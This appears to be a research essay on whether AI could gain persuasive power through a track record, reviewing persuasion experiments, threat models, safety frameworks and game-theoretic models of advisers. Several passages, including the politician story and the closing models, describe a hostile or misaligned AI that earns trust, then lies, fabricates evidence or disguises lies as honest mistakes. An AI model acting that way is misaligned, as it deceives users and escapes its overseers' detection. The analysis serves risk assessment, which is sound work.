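# Would advanced AI gain persuasive power by building a reputation over time?

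## The question and the argument behind it

AI persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do through communication with an AI system. Researchers have studied it heavily. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has alone run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). In the usual experiment, a participant rates her agreement with a statement, chats with an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes, and rates her agreement again, all in one sitting. In everyday use, however, people return to the same assistant for months and sometimes find out whether its advice was good.

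Suppose a woman's country is debating compulsory voting, and a chatbot on a website she has never used argues for it. She thinks a couple of the arguments are decent and closes the tab. Now suppose the same arguments, word for word, come from the assistant she has used for two years. That assistant found a tax deduction she had missed, told her to have a doctor look at a mole that turned out to need removing, and talked her out of joining a firm that folded six months later. She knows no more about voting laws than in the first case, but it is plausible that her history with the assistant makes her more likely to be persuaded.

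*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that persuasion experiments mostly leave out users' history with an AI. If repeated use builds trust, this omission could lead the experiments to understate how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. They could instead overstate it if repeated use teaches people to spot a bad adviser, since participants in a short chat with an unfamiliar AI have no chance to learn this.

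### Persuasion, trust and reputation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or dishonestly. Some researchers define it differently. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, counts relationship-building as a form of persuasion. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) splits AI influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. For the woman and her assistant, it helps to treat the relationship and the persuasion separately, because the question is whether the relationship makes the assistant more persuasive.

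Trust is a person's expectation that an adviser is both able and willing to give good advice. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and experimenters measure it by counting how often she adopts it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that other factors can also affect. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on an adviser they don't fully trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI was "terrible at math" but relied on it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and argue that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether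 people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its mistakes. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, found a stronger link between trust and intended reliance among participants who knew more about finance.

A persuader wants people to rely on it. A user who complains about her assistant but follows its advice anyway is still influenced by it, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect that.

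An adviser's track record is its past advice and how that advice turned out. Its reputation is what an audience believes about its ability and motives, based on the track record or on what others say. So someone can trust an assistant the first day she uses it. Lee and See describe how gossip and formal roles shape trust in people one has never met. They note that people trust engineers as a class because of the training and regulation behind the job, regardless of what they know about a particular engineer. A new user may likewise trust a popular AI product because strangers have had good experiences with it.

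Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the adviser's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate distrust with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. They also describe the specificity of trust, which is how closely it attaches to particular functions of a machine. If the woman's trust were highly specific, she would believe her assistant about deductions but have no settled view of how reliable it is on voting laws.

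Trust in an adviser's ability also differs from trust in its motives. The standard scheme in this literature, which Lee and See take from a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, has three parts: ability, integrity (keeping to principles one finds acceptable) and benevolence (having one's interests at heart). Integrity and benevolence both concern motive (in an older formula that Lee and See also cite, whether the adviser has a motive to lie). People can judge these qualities separately. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant embedded in a discussion page and measured all three. Users who saw the assistant as more intelligent rated it higher on all three. Those who saw it as more like a person rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably higher on ability or integrity once the researchers controlled for perceived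 intelligence. These are correlations from one brief encounter, so they do not show how such judgments develop over years of use.

Two years of correct tax advice are good evidence of an adviser's ability but much weaker evidence of motive, since an adviser with an agenda about voting laws has no reason to get anyone's taxes wrong. People may still infer good motives from good advice. Lee and See report research on close relationships in which trust rests on predictability early on and later on something nearer to faith. They report a similar progression among workers adapting to new technology, who went from trial and error to understanding and then to faith.

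### What a stranger's chatbot can do in one conversation

To judge how much a track record would add to an AI's persuasive power, we need to know how persuasive AI is without one. The best measure comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June and reports four studies with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the three studies on opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human trying to move them towards that position, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

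The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on which policies to argue about and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for each group relative to the control, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
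| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | A prompt to supply information | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human length and speed. The full-speed AI made roughly 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also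 very poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

A fourth study measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. It compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Linch objects that giving away fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donation decisions, which seems right, though the study did involve real money and professional fundraisers.

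The persuaders and participants were strangers, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Some will have guessed, and their existing views of chatbots may have influenced them, but a personal history with this adviser cannot explain any of the 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues list the absence of relationships among the study's limitations because humans might be more persuasive with people they know. Doctors write to their own patients and friends write to friends, and an AI that beats strangers might not beat them. The argument about reputation concerns the opposite case, in which the AI is the familiar party.

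The effects of a single conversation also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey. About four and a half months after the donation study, the researchers could not detect an effect on a new decision about whether to donate. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether many conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

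### The four premises

The argument that an AI could gain persuasive power through its reputation needs four things to be true.

1. Good service over time raises people's trust in an AI.
2. Trust makes the same message more persuasive.
3. Trust that an AI earns where people can check its advice carries over to subjects where they cannot.
4. The persuader can use that trust before losing it.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, presents most of this argument through a story about a politician. The politician's AI raises concerns about an infrastructure bill. The politician ignores them, the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spends hours helping to limit the damage. The politician learns to listen when the AI pushes back. Later the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against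 the politician. It uses the same helpful tone in which it has said many surprising things that were true, so the politician has no particular reason to suspect this one. The author remarks that the AI may not even need to be that good at persuasion, because much of the influence comes from "legibly succeeding", which means succeeding where people can see it.

The story combines the AI's track record with other means of influence. The AI has also fabricated a think-tank report, some of the letters from constituents are synthetic, and when the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments. An AI with that much control over what someone reads could do a lot of harm with no reputation at all. A test of the argument has to keep the message and the surrounding evidence the same and change only the track record, as in the example of the woman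 and her two chatbots.

Each premise can fail on its own. If people begin by trusting AI almost completely, good service can add little trust, and a track record mainly creates chances for disappointment. Experiments on how people adjust their trust bear directly on this. The premise that trust strengthens a message is easy to confuse with an effect of exposure, because people who trust an assistant also talk to it more and so hear more of its arguments. It is also unclear how trust would combine with the large number of claims that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Trust might add to the effect of those claims or replace it, since someone who trusts the source may accept a one-sentence conclusion and never ask for the 37 claims.

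I think carry-over matters most if the worry is about politics or other subjects where people never find out whether the advice was right. A tax assessment or a biopsy can show whether an assistant was right about a tax return or a mole, but there is no similar check on its advice about compulsory voting. If people trust an AI only on the subjects where it earned that trust, the argument applies only to those subjects. The fourth premise is about timing, because a persuader whose first abuse is discovered quickly can exploit the trust only once. One abuse may still be enough, if the politician fires the adviser before anyone exposes the lie. And on subjects where people cannot check the advice, the abuse may never show up in the track record.

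Readers of the LessWrong essay objected that governments already depend on technical advisers who know far more than the people they advise, and who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or carry political biases. One commenter wrote that such advisers have real influence but are not "extremely persuasive", and that democracies have survived them. The author replied that human advisers rarely reach many decision-makers at once, and that politicians have so far done most of the important thinking about an adviser's incentives themselves, which they may stop doing as AI takes over more of the work. The commenter also thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for deferring to a competent machine. It counts under the definition above, since the advice changes what the politician does. The distinction still matters for measurement, because an AI could gain this kind of influence by being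 right very often, without being unusually good at arguing, and a test of how well it argues with strangers would not measure this.

### Who the persuader might be

The persuader in the four premises could be an AI pursuing aims of its own that its developers neither intended nor noticed, which is the danger people usually have in mind. It could equally be the operator, the company that runs the assistant and decides what it will and will not say. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that when rival campaigns all use the same few AI systems, the companies behind those systems gain leverage by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access.

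The persuader could also be a third party that pays or directs the operator, or that interferes with the system without the operator's knowledge. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, imagine people coming to trust and defer to AI systems funded by advertising, with the highest bidder controlling the systems' biases. The LessWrong essay mentions a covert version, in which a foreign state tampers with a model's training data to give the model a secret loyalty.

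These persuaders differ in what they stand to lose. A company that slants its own assistant risks losing customers. An advertiser relies on trust that the company earned, and if users notice, most of the damage falls on the company, which gives it a reason to refuse or to charge a lot. A foreign state has no stake in the product's reputation. It is harder to say what an AI with its own aims would lose, because that depends on what it wants and whether it expects to be around later.

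Persuasive power is also different from its misuse. If an assistant has been right about a person's affairs for two years, that record is a good reason for her to give its word more weight than a stranger's. An adviser that could never gain influence by being reliable would be close to useless. Hackenburg and colleagues allow that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, provided that what it tells them is accurate and replaces something worse. The woman who gives more weight to her assistant's views on compulsory voting may be making no mistake if it is as careful and disinterested about voting laws as it was about her taxes, though her two years of experience give her little evidence of whether it is.

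## Do accounts of AI persuasion risk leave trust-building out?

People who write about how AI persuasion could go wrong do discuss trust-building, but those who run experiments on AI persuasion have mostly overlooked it. Companies and regulators define manipulation broadly enough to cover influence that builds up over months, but they do little to make anyone test for it.

### Written threat models

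Several published threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about, include trust, and one of them contains most of the reputation argument. A threat model about persuasion could easily leave trust out, though. It could describe an AI that learns from millions of conversations which arguments work on which kinds of people, then uses them on someone it has never met.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was the usual example of a capable language model, Barnes doubts that short conversations can do much to persuade people. Gullibility would have harmed our ancestors, so evolution should have left strangers few easy ways to change what we do, and political canvassing in the United States seems to have had little effect. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but a campaign cannot supply every voter with a friend. An AI that people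 talked to every day might get around that limit, and Barnes compares its possible influence to that of "an opinionated and charismatic spouse".

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weaken the doubt about short conversations in one respect, because an unfamiliar AI moved people's opinions substantially. Most of that effect had faded months later, but Barnes suggests that a persuader could deal with fading by becoming the source a person trusts most, so that they come back before the effect wears off. It would then not need to change their mind permanently in one conversation.

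Barnes then describes an "assistant bot" that gives a person correct and relevant information about daily life, on matters where she knows the truth. She therefore starts to ask its advice on questions where she does not know the truth, and expects it to be more reliable than her friends. She reads its personalised news summaries, which largely determine what she hears about, and she ends up locked in to the product. The example illustrates the third premise of the reputation argument, that trust carries over from subjects where people can check the advice to subjects where they cannot.

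Barnes mostly assumes the carry-over rather than arguing for it, defining the assistant bot as one that about half of users come to defer to in this way. Barnes gives a 30% chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce such a system at least a year before AI becomes capable of long-term strategic planning, and calls the figure "very made-up". The figure is a guess about whether anyone could build an assistant with this effect, so it isn't evidence that good assistants tend to have it.

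*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the essay about the politician, also puts the source's track record of being trustworthy and useful first in a list of eight things that shape what people believe. The essay calls this track record "a primary advantage" for the AI. The list also includes the beliefs of people nearby, repeated exposure to a claim, and the evidence itself.

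According to the author, people go wrong by picturing a persuasive AI as a salesman. Listeners have good reason to be on guard with a salesman, but believing a very capable AI will usually be in their interest. A politician who double-checks everything the AI tells her will also work more slowly than a rival who doesn't. That competition could push her to follow the AI's advice even if her trust in it never rises, so this point is about reliance rather than trust.

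The author formed these views partly while running tabletop exercises designed by the *AI 2027* team, which published a forecast of rapid AI progress. At one point, AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold, and the players must decide how persuasive it is. The author thinks most players guess too low. This is an impression from a game, and it concerns AI far more capable than any tested on the public.

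Other threat models involve a different kind of trust. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) predict that AI systems will form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. They write that once a user trusts a social chatbot, that trust "may be leveraged to achieve some specific persuasive goal". Their main examples are companion chatbots, including Xiaoice and Replika. Xiaoice, which Microsoft created in Asia, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. An in-house study found that its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Replika users soon felt comfortable telling it intimate details of their lives.

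Burtell and Woodside imagine a user asking her virtual partner what to have for dinner, and the partner naming a restaurant that has paid to be mentioned. In another example, the partner asks what she thought of a political debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one of the candidates. In both examples, the user listens because she is fond of the chatbot, which need not have been right about anything before.

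Being likeable is also the main route to trust in the most systematic of these works. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, most of them at Google DeepMind, map the psychological mechanisms through which AI can persuade. "Trust and rapport" is the first mechanism on the map, and they list six features of a model that contribute to it:

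- politeness
- shared interests
- mimicry of the user
- praise and flattery
- sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right
- statements about the relationship, such as simulated empathy

An AI could have all six and still give terrible advice. The map lists "fake expertise" under deception, but it has no separate entry for an AI that proves it is an expert and later takes advantage of having done so. El-Sayed and colleagues do say that their list is incomplete and that they kept only mechanisms with clear links to persuasion in existing research.

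Part of the explanation may be how El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion. They separate rational persuasion, which relies on facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They focus on the harm that manipulation does to a person's decision-making, whatever the outcome. But a record of good advice is trustworthy evidence about an adviser. Someone who believes her assistant because it is usually right is reasoning well, and she may be reasoning the same way on the day it misleads her. El-Sayed and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that trust makes people more receptive to good arguments and can also help a manipulator.

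They also write that long interactions allow persuasion in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments". This is another way time could matter, and it doesn't require the user's trust to grow. An assistant could nudge someone a little each week while her opinion of it stayed the same.

Auditors can check transcripts for flattery and fake empathy, which an assistant might use to make people like it. But if it earns trust by being right, the transcripts will be full of good advice and will look the same whether or not someone intends to exploit that trust later.

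Threat models do include trust-building, but it is fair to criticize the idea that AI would gain persuasive power through its track record for resting mostly on plausibility. Experiments are needed to measure the size of this effect, and until recently researchers studying AI persuasion had hardly tested it.

### Persuasion experiments

Jones and colleagues write that the design of AI persuasion studies "tends to neglect the role of trust in the persuader". They find this odd because decades of research on persuasion between people show that a source's credibility affects how much its message persuades. According to their review, no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically examined repeated interaction or varied the AI's accuracy, either as described to participants or as they observed it.

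Trust-building is neglected partly because of how the field began. In the early studies, people read a single paragraph written by a language model, which gave them little basis for trusting it as an adviser. Researchers later switched to live conversations, and have since tested whether AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, change their forecasts, influence what they buy and get them to give to charity. These conversations were much more realistic, but participants often encountered the AI for the first time in the experiment.

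Some study designs come closer than others to testing how trust in an AI develops over time. A few researchers have told participants that a text came from an AI or from a human, which tests what people think of AI in general but not what they have learned about one adviser. Others have had each participant complete several rounds, but Jones and colleagues point out that these researchers did so to gain statistical power or to compare the same person under different conditions, not to study how trust develops. Long follow-ups like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues don't test this either, because they only track how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

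Companies use a similar design. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a three-phase study of manipulation. Researchers first measure participants' attitudes. They then randomly assign them to a comparison condition without AI or to one of two AI conditions, called "explicit" and "non-explicit" steering. Finally, they measure participants' attitudes again, along with their behaviour. Measuring behaviour improves on asking for opinions alone, but participants have no chance in any phase to find out whether the AI's earlier advice was good.

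Psychologists have studied track records for decades. In a judge-advisor experiment, one person (the judge) makes an estimate or a choice, sees an adviser's recommendation, and decides whether to revise. Several of these experiments have found that judges rely more on advisers who have been more accurate in the past. Researchers have found similar effects for automated systems whose accuracy participants could observe.

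In these experiments, however, the advice is usually a number, a choice between two options or a fixed piece of text. The adviser cannot answer an objection, flatter the judge or make dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes. For a long time, therefore, one group of researchers studied track records using advisers who could not argue, while another studied arguments from AI systems with no track record.

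Jones and colleagues gave participants four conversations in which an AI built up a good or bad record, then a fifth that tested how much they relied on it. Each conversation lasted at most five minutes, so the record took no more than 20 minutes to build. It was also based on questions with objectively correct answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. This is a much better test of the reputation argument than a single conversation with an unfamiliar AI, but it is still far from the case of someone who gets tax and medical advice from an AI for two years and then discusses compulsory voting with it.

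Experiments on AI persuasion mostly leave out trust-building, but the effect of an adviser's past accuracy is a standard subject in research on advice.

### Company and government frameworks

The leading AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they look for in a new model and how they will respond if they find them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

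OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would prioritise risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It would address persuasion outside the framework, through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion had failed. Influence that an assistant earned through years of good service would be hard to measure and would not be instantaneous, though it might be impossible to remedy if people had made important decisions because of it.

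The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks for further research. He had liked that the first version included it, and thought other companies' frameworks should too. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) was more sympathetic to OpenAI, and thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He noted that the risk is hard to evaluate before a model's release, and considered it vaguer than the risk that AI will help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack.

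The subject returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's obligations under Californian and European rules. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks it covers. OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand.

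This argument has some merit for reputation, because users' trust in a new product develops after release. But OpenAI's examples of what its monitoring looks for are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, in which outsiders misuse the product. A system designed to catch these could easily miss an assistant that was exploiting its own users' trust. And if OpenAI itself were slanting the assistant, the company would be responsible for monitoring its own conduct.

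One of OpenAI's benchmarks for severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But a gradual change in what millions of people think about voting laws would be hard to describe as an incident, however much it mattered.

The wording of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to the reputation argument. The framework defines a level of manipulative capability at which a model could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", with severe harm as a likely result. That description could cover two years of conversations as well as a single evening. But Google sets no minimum number of sessions for its tests, and it too calls this part of its framework exploratory. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release and says it may also use monitoring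 afterwards.

Google classifies manipulation as a form of misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. That definition covers a foreign state or a fraudster, but it fits poorly when a company slants its own assistant. Google considers ordinary controls such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient for insiders, but those controls are meant to stop rogue employees, not company policy. A separate part of the framework covers an AI pursuing its own aims. The first warning level there concerns whether the model understands its situation and can get around oversight, and does not mention how much people trust it.

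The European Union goes further by making the assessment compulsory for companies that follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines this as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed at either the public on a large scale or individuals who make high-stakes decisions. The politician in the LessWrong essay makes such decisions. The definition particularly emphasises "multi-turn interactions" and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

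A multi-turn interaction can be over in ten minutes, so this definition does not by itself require anyone to run a test lasting weeks. A better basis for such a test is the code's standard of external validity, which says that an evaluation's results should be a usable guide to how a model behaves outside it. One way for a company to show this is to document how the test differs from real use. The difference is large if the company tests manipulation on strangers for fifteen minutes and then sells an assistant that people keep for years.

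On 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office and signatories of the code discussed how information about real-world use could complement evaluations before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The discussion concerned risks in general, but a study of trust would need this kind of information.

Neither Google's nor OpenAI's framework commits the company to testing manipulation over repeated use, and the EU's definition does not require it. Adding such a commitment would raise the question of whether to test the model or the product, because the frameworks apply to models while users mostly form opinions about products. When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, the name and chat history can stay the same, and users may trust the new model because of what the old one did for them. Testing the new model before release on people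 who have never used the assistant would miss this trust.

### Why long tests are rare

The most obvious obstacle is money. *Risks from AI persuasion* includes an estimate that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats with people paid $20 an hour, or a little over $3 per chat. At the same hourly rate, paying one person to use an assistant for 20 minutes a day for a year would cost about $2,400. Researchers could save most of this by recruiting people who already use an assistant, but then they couldn't control who had received good advice in the past.

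That control makes an experiment informative. People who trust their assistants probably differ from people who don't in many other ways, including how easily they change their minds. To isolate the effect of the track record, a researcher has to assign the good and bad advisers at random. Jones and colleagues could do this because a wrong answer to a physics puzzle does little harm, and their consent form warned participants of some deception. No ethics board would let them give half their participants bad advice about taxes and moles for two years.

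Long tests also fit poorly with how companies release models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it was improving models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, and was building automated evaluations to keep up. A one-year study of trust could finish after the company had replaced the model being tested. The results would still be useful if trust works similarly across models, but they would come too late to inform the decision to release that model.

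Longer studies are still possible, and one experiment in 2026 ran for eight weeks. AI companies are best placed to run even longer ones, because they can follow the same users for years and already test product changes on them. Barnes expected opinion change to become easier to measure once people talked to AI regularly, but was discussing how someone might train an AI to be persuasive. A company that could measure how far its assistant had moved users' opinions over a year could also use that measurement to train the assistant to move them further.

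## Reputation when the adviser's motives are hidden

Someone who has used an assistant for two years has evidence about it that no participant in a fifteen-minute experiment could have. How much that evidence helps depends on whether she is judging the assistant's ability or its motives. Economists have studied the problem of motives since the 1980s, using small mathematical models in which an adviser has useful information and a listener decides whether to believe the adviser. The advisers in these papers are mostly people, such as financial gurus and policy experts, but much of the reasoning also applies to an AI system or a company that controls one.

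### What ten correct answers reveal

Bayes' rule describes how a rational person revises her beliefs when she gets new evidence. She starts with odds between two hypotheses, multiplies them by the probability of the evidence if the first is true, and divides by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose the woman from the tax example thinks her assistant is right either 95% of the time or 60% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, so ten correct answers take her from even odds to about 99 to 1. A mistake shifts the odds more than a correct answer does, because an assistant that is right 95% of the time makes so few mistakes. A wrong eleventh answer would divide the odds by eight, leaving her at about 12 to 1. She can therefore learn about the assistant's ability quite quickly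 if she can check its advice.

Now suppose she already knows that the assistant is capable, and wonders whether it is friendly or hostile. Hostile here means that the assistant, or whoever controls it, would gain from misleading her at some point. A hostile adviser that tells the truth while it waits for a better occasion to deceive her is just as likely as a friendly one to give her ten correct answers. The likelihood ratio is 1, so ten correct answers don't change her odds on its motives, and neither would ten thousand. This is called pooling, which means that honest and dishonest advisers behave alike.

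Pooling can also be partial. If a friendly adviser always told the truth and a hostile one told it nine times out of ten, ten true answers would move even odds that the adviser is friendly to about 2.9 to 1. That is some evidence of good motives, but much weaker than the evidence the same ten answers gave of ability.

Bad advisers probably also differ in how patient they are. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that her assistant is friendly, a 20% chance that it is hostile and impatient, and a 20% chance that it is hostile and patient. Two years of good advice might rule out the impatient kind, which would have lied by then. Her estimate of the chance that the assistant is friendly then rises to 0.6/0.8, or 75%, and stays there however long the good advice continues. A long record is therefore some evidence of motive, because it excludes greedy and clumsy advisers, but it cannot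 exclude patient ones.

### Building credibility and cashing it in

Every true answer a hostile adviser gives while building a reputation helps a person it would rather mislead. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed when building a reputation is still worthwhile for such an adviser. In Sobel's theory, an adviser can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Under some conditions, the adviser then benefits if it chooses to "cash in on his reputation". Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, brought the idea to political science, using spies as one example, and observed that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to get better opportunities later.

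In a two-round example, the truth in each round is A or B, with equal probability. The adviser knows which it is and tells the listener A or B, truthfully or not. The listener guesses, then learns the right answer. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the adviser is friendly, in which case it always tells the truth. A hostile adviser gains the stake for that round if she guesses wrong and loses the same amount if she guesses right.

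In the second round a hostile adviser lies, because there is no later round in which its reputation would matter. The listener knows this, but if she still estimates a 0.6 probability that the adviser is honest, she should follow the advice, because it will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A hostile adviser can tell the truth in the first round, losing the first stake, and then lie to win the second. It can instead lie at once and win the first stake, but that lie exposes it. The listener then ignores it in the second round and guesses, so the adviser gains nothing on average in that round. Telling the truth first gives the adviser the second stake minus the first, so it is the better plan when the second stake is more than twice the first.

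| First stake | Second stake | Truth first, then a lie | Lie at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

With stakes of 1 and 10, the hostile adviser tells the truth in the first round, as a friendly one would, and deceives the listener in the second. The listener loses the larger stake 40% of the time, even though she updated correctly and following the advice was still her best choice. The first answer was true but contained no information about the adviser's motive.

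The LessWrong essay's story about a politician's AI has the same structure. The AI first gives accurate warnings about an infrastructure bill, then lies about the human adviser when it has more to gain. The woman's tax deduction would also be a small first stake for anyone whose real interest was her vote.

A more suspicious listener learns more. Suppose her initial estimate that the adviser is friendly is 0.4 instead of 0.6. If hostile advisers always told the truth in the first round, her estimate would still be 0.4 in the second and she would have no reason to follow the advice, so they would gain nothing by waiting. If they always lied in the first round, a true answer would prove that the adviser was friendly, and a hostile adviser would then do better by telling the truth. With stakes of 1 in the first round and 10 in the second, the equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side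 gains by changing) falls between these. A hostile adviser tells the truth two-thirds of the time in the first round, and a true answer raises the listener's estimate to 0.5. She therefore catches a third of hostile advisers while only the small stake is at risk, whereas the listener who started at 0.6 catches none.

If people trust an AI from the first day because of what others say about it, a hostile AI can skip the risky work of earning their trust and wait for a chance to exploit it.

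### When betrayal pays

Most advisers expect more than two rounds, and they rarely know which will be the last. A standard calculation from the theory of repeated games covers this case. An adviser does better by betraying the listener when

G > q × δr/(1 − δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- G is the one-off gain from the betrayal.
- q is the probability that the listener detects it.
- r is what the adviser gets from continued trust in each period.
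- δ, the discount factor, is how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if the adviser is impatient or if the relationship might end soon.

The right-hand side is the adviser's expected loss from getting caught. Trust in the next period is worth δr today, trust in the period after that is worth δ²r, and so on, for a total of δr/(1 − δ). The adviser loses this total with probability q.

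With r = 1 and δ = 0.95, the series adds up to 19. If the listener is certain to notice a betrayal, it benefits the adviser only if it is worth more than 19 periods of trust. If she notices only 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 1.9. The threshold is the same for an adviser that plans to keep betraying her until she catches it, provided each opportunity is equally good. At a 10% detection rate, such an adviser would get away with it about nine times before she caught it.

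r depends on who the persuader is. If a company slants its own assistant, r is roughly the profit it expects from keeping its users. If a foreign state has secretly tampered with the model, r is only the value of being able to influence users secretly again, which may be small if the tampering was meant for one occasion, such as an election.

For an AI with aims of its own, a lot depends on δ. If there is a 20% chance each period that the developer replaces it with a model that does not share its aims, δ falls from 0.95 to 0.76, and the threshold at certain detection falls from 19 to about 3.2. Such an AI has more reason to betray people early and over small things. This could be better for the people using it, since they can learn from early betrayals over small stakes without losing much. An AI that expected to be around for decades would behave well for longer and betray them only when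 it had a lot to gain.

Two of these quantities are guesses in any real case. Nobody outside a company knows what it would earn from slanting an assistant, and q depends on whether the advice can be checked at all. The formula also assumes that detection destroys trust completely and permanently. Both experiments on trust loss and theoretical work bear on that assumption.

### Lies that pass for mistakes

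In the two-round example the adviser knows the truth, so a single wrong answer proves that it lied. Real advisers also make honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's theory to advisers with imperfect information, such as company insiders and market gurus who can move prices with their announcements and profit from the movement. Since even an honest guru gets some forecasts wrong, the public cannot tell whether a bad forecast was a lie. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Benabou and Laroque concluded that where honesty is hard to verify, the law may need to restrict trading by insiders.

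A hostile adviser can pass off occasional lies as honest mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest adviser is right 80% of the time. A hostile one has equally good information but lies in one answer out of ten, which lowers its accuracy to 74%. A listener who starts out 60% confident that her adviser is honest would still be 54% confident after a wrong answer. If the adviser is hostile, she needs to check about 320 answers, on average, before she can be 95% sure of it. At one checked answer a week, that takes about six years, and about 32 of those answers will have been lies. A sensible liar would also save its lies for the questions that matter most, and a tally of right and wrong answers would count them the same as any other error.

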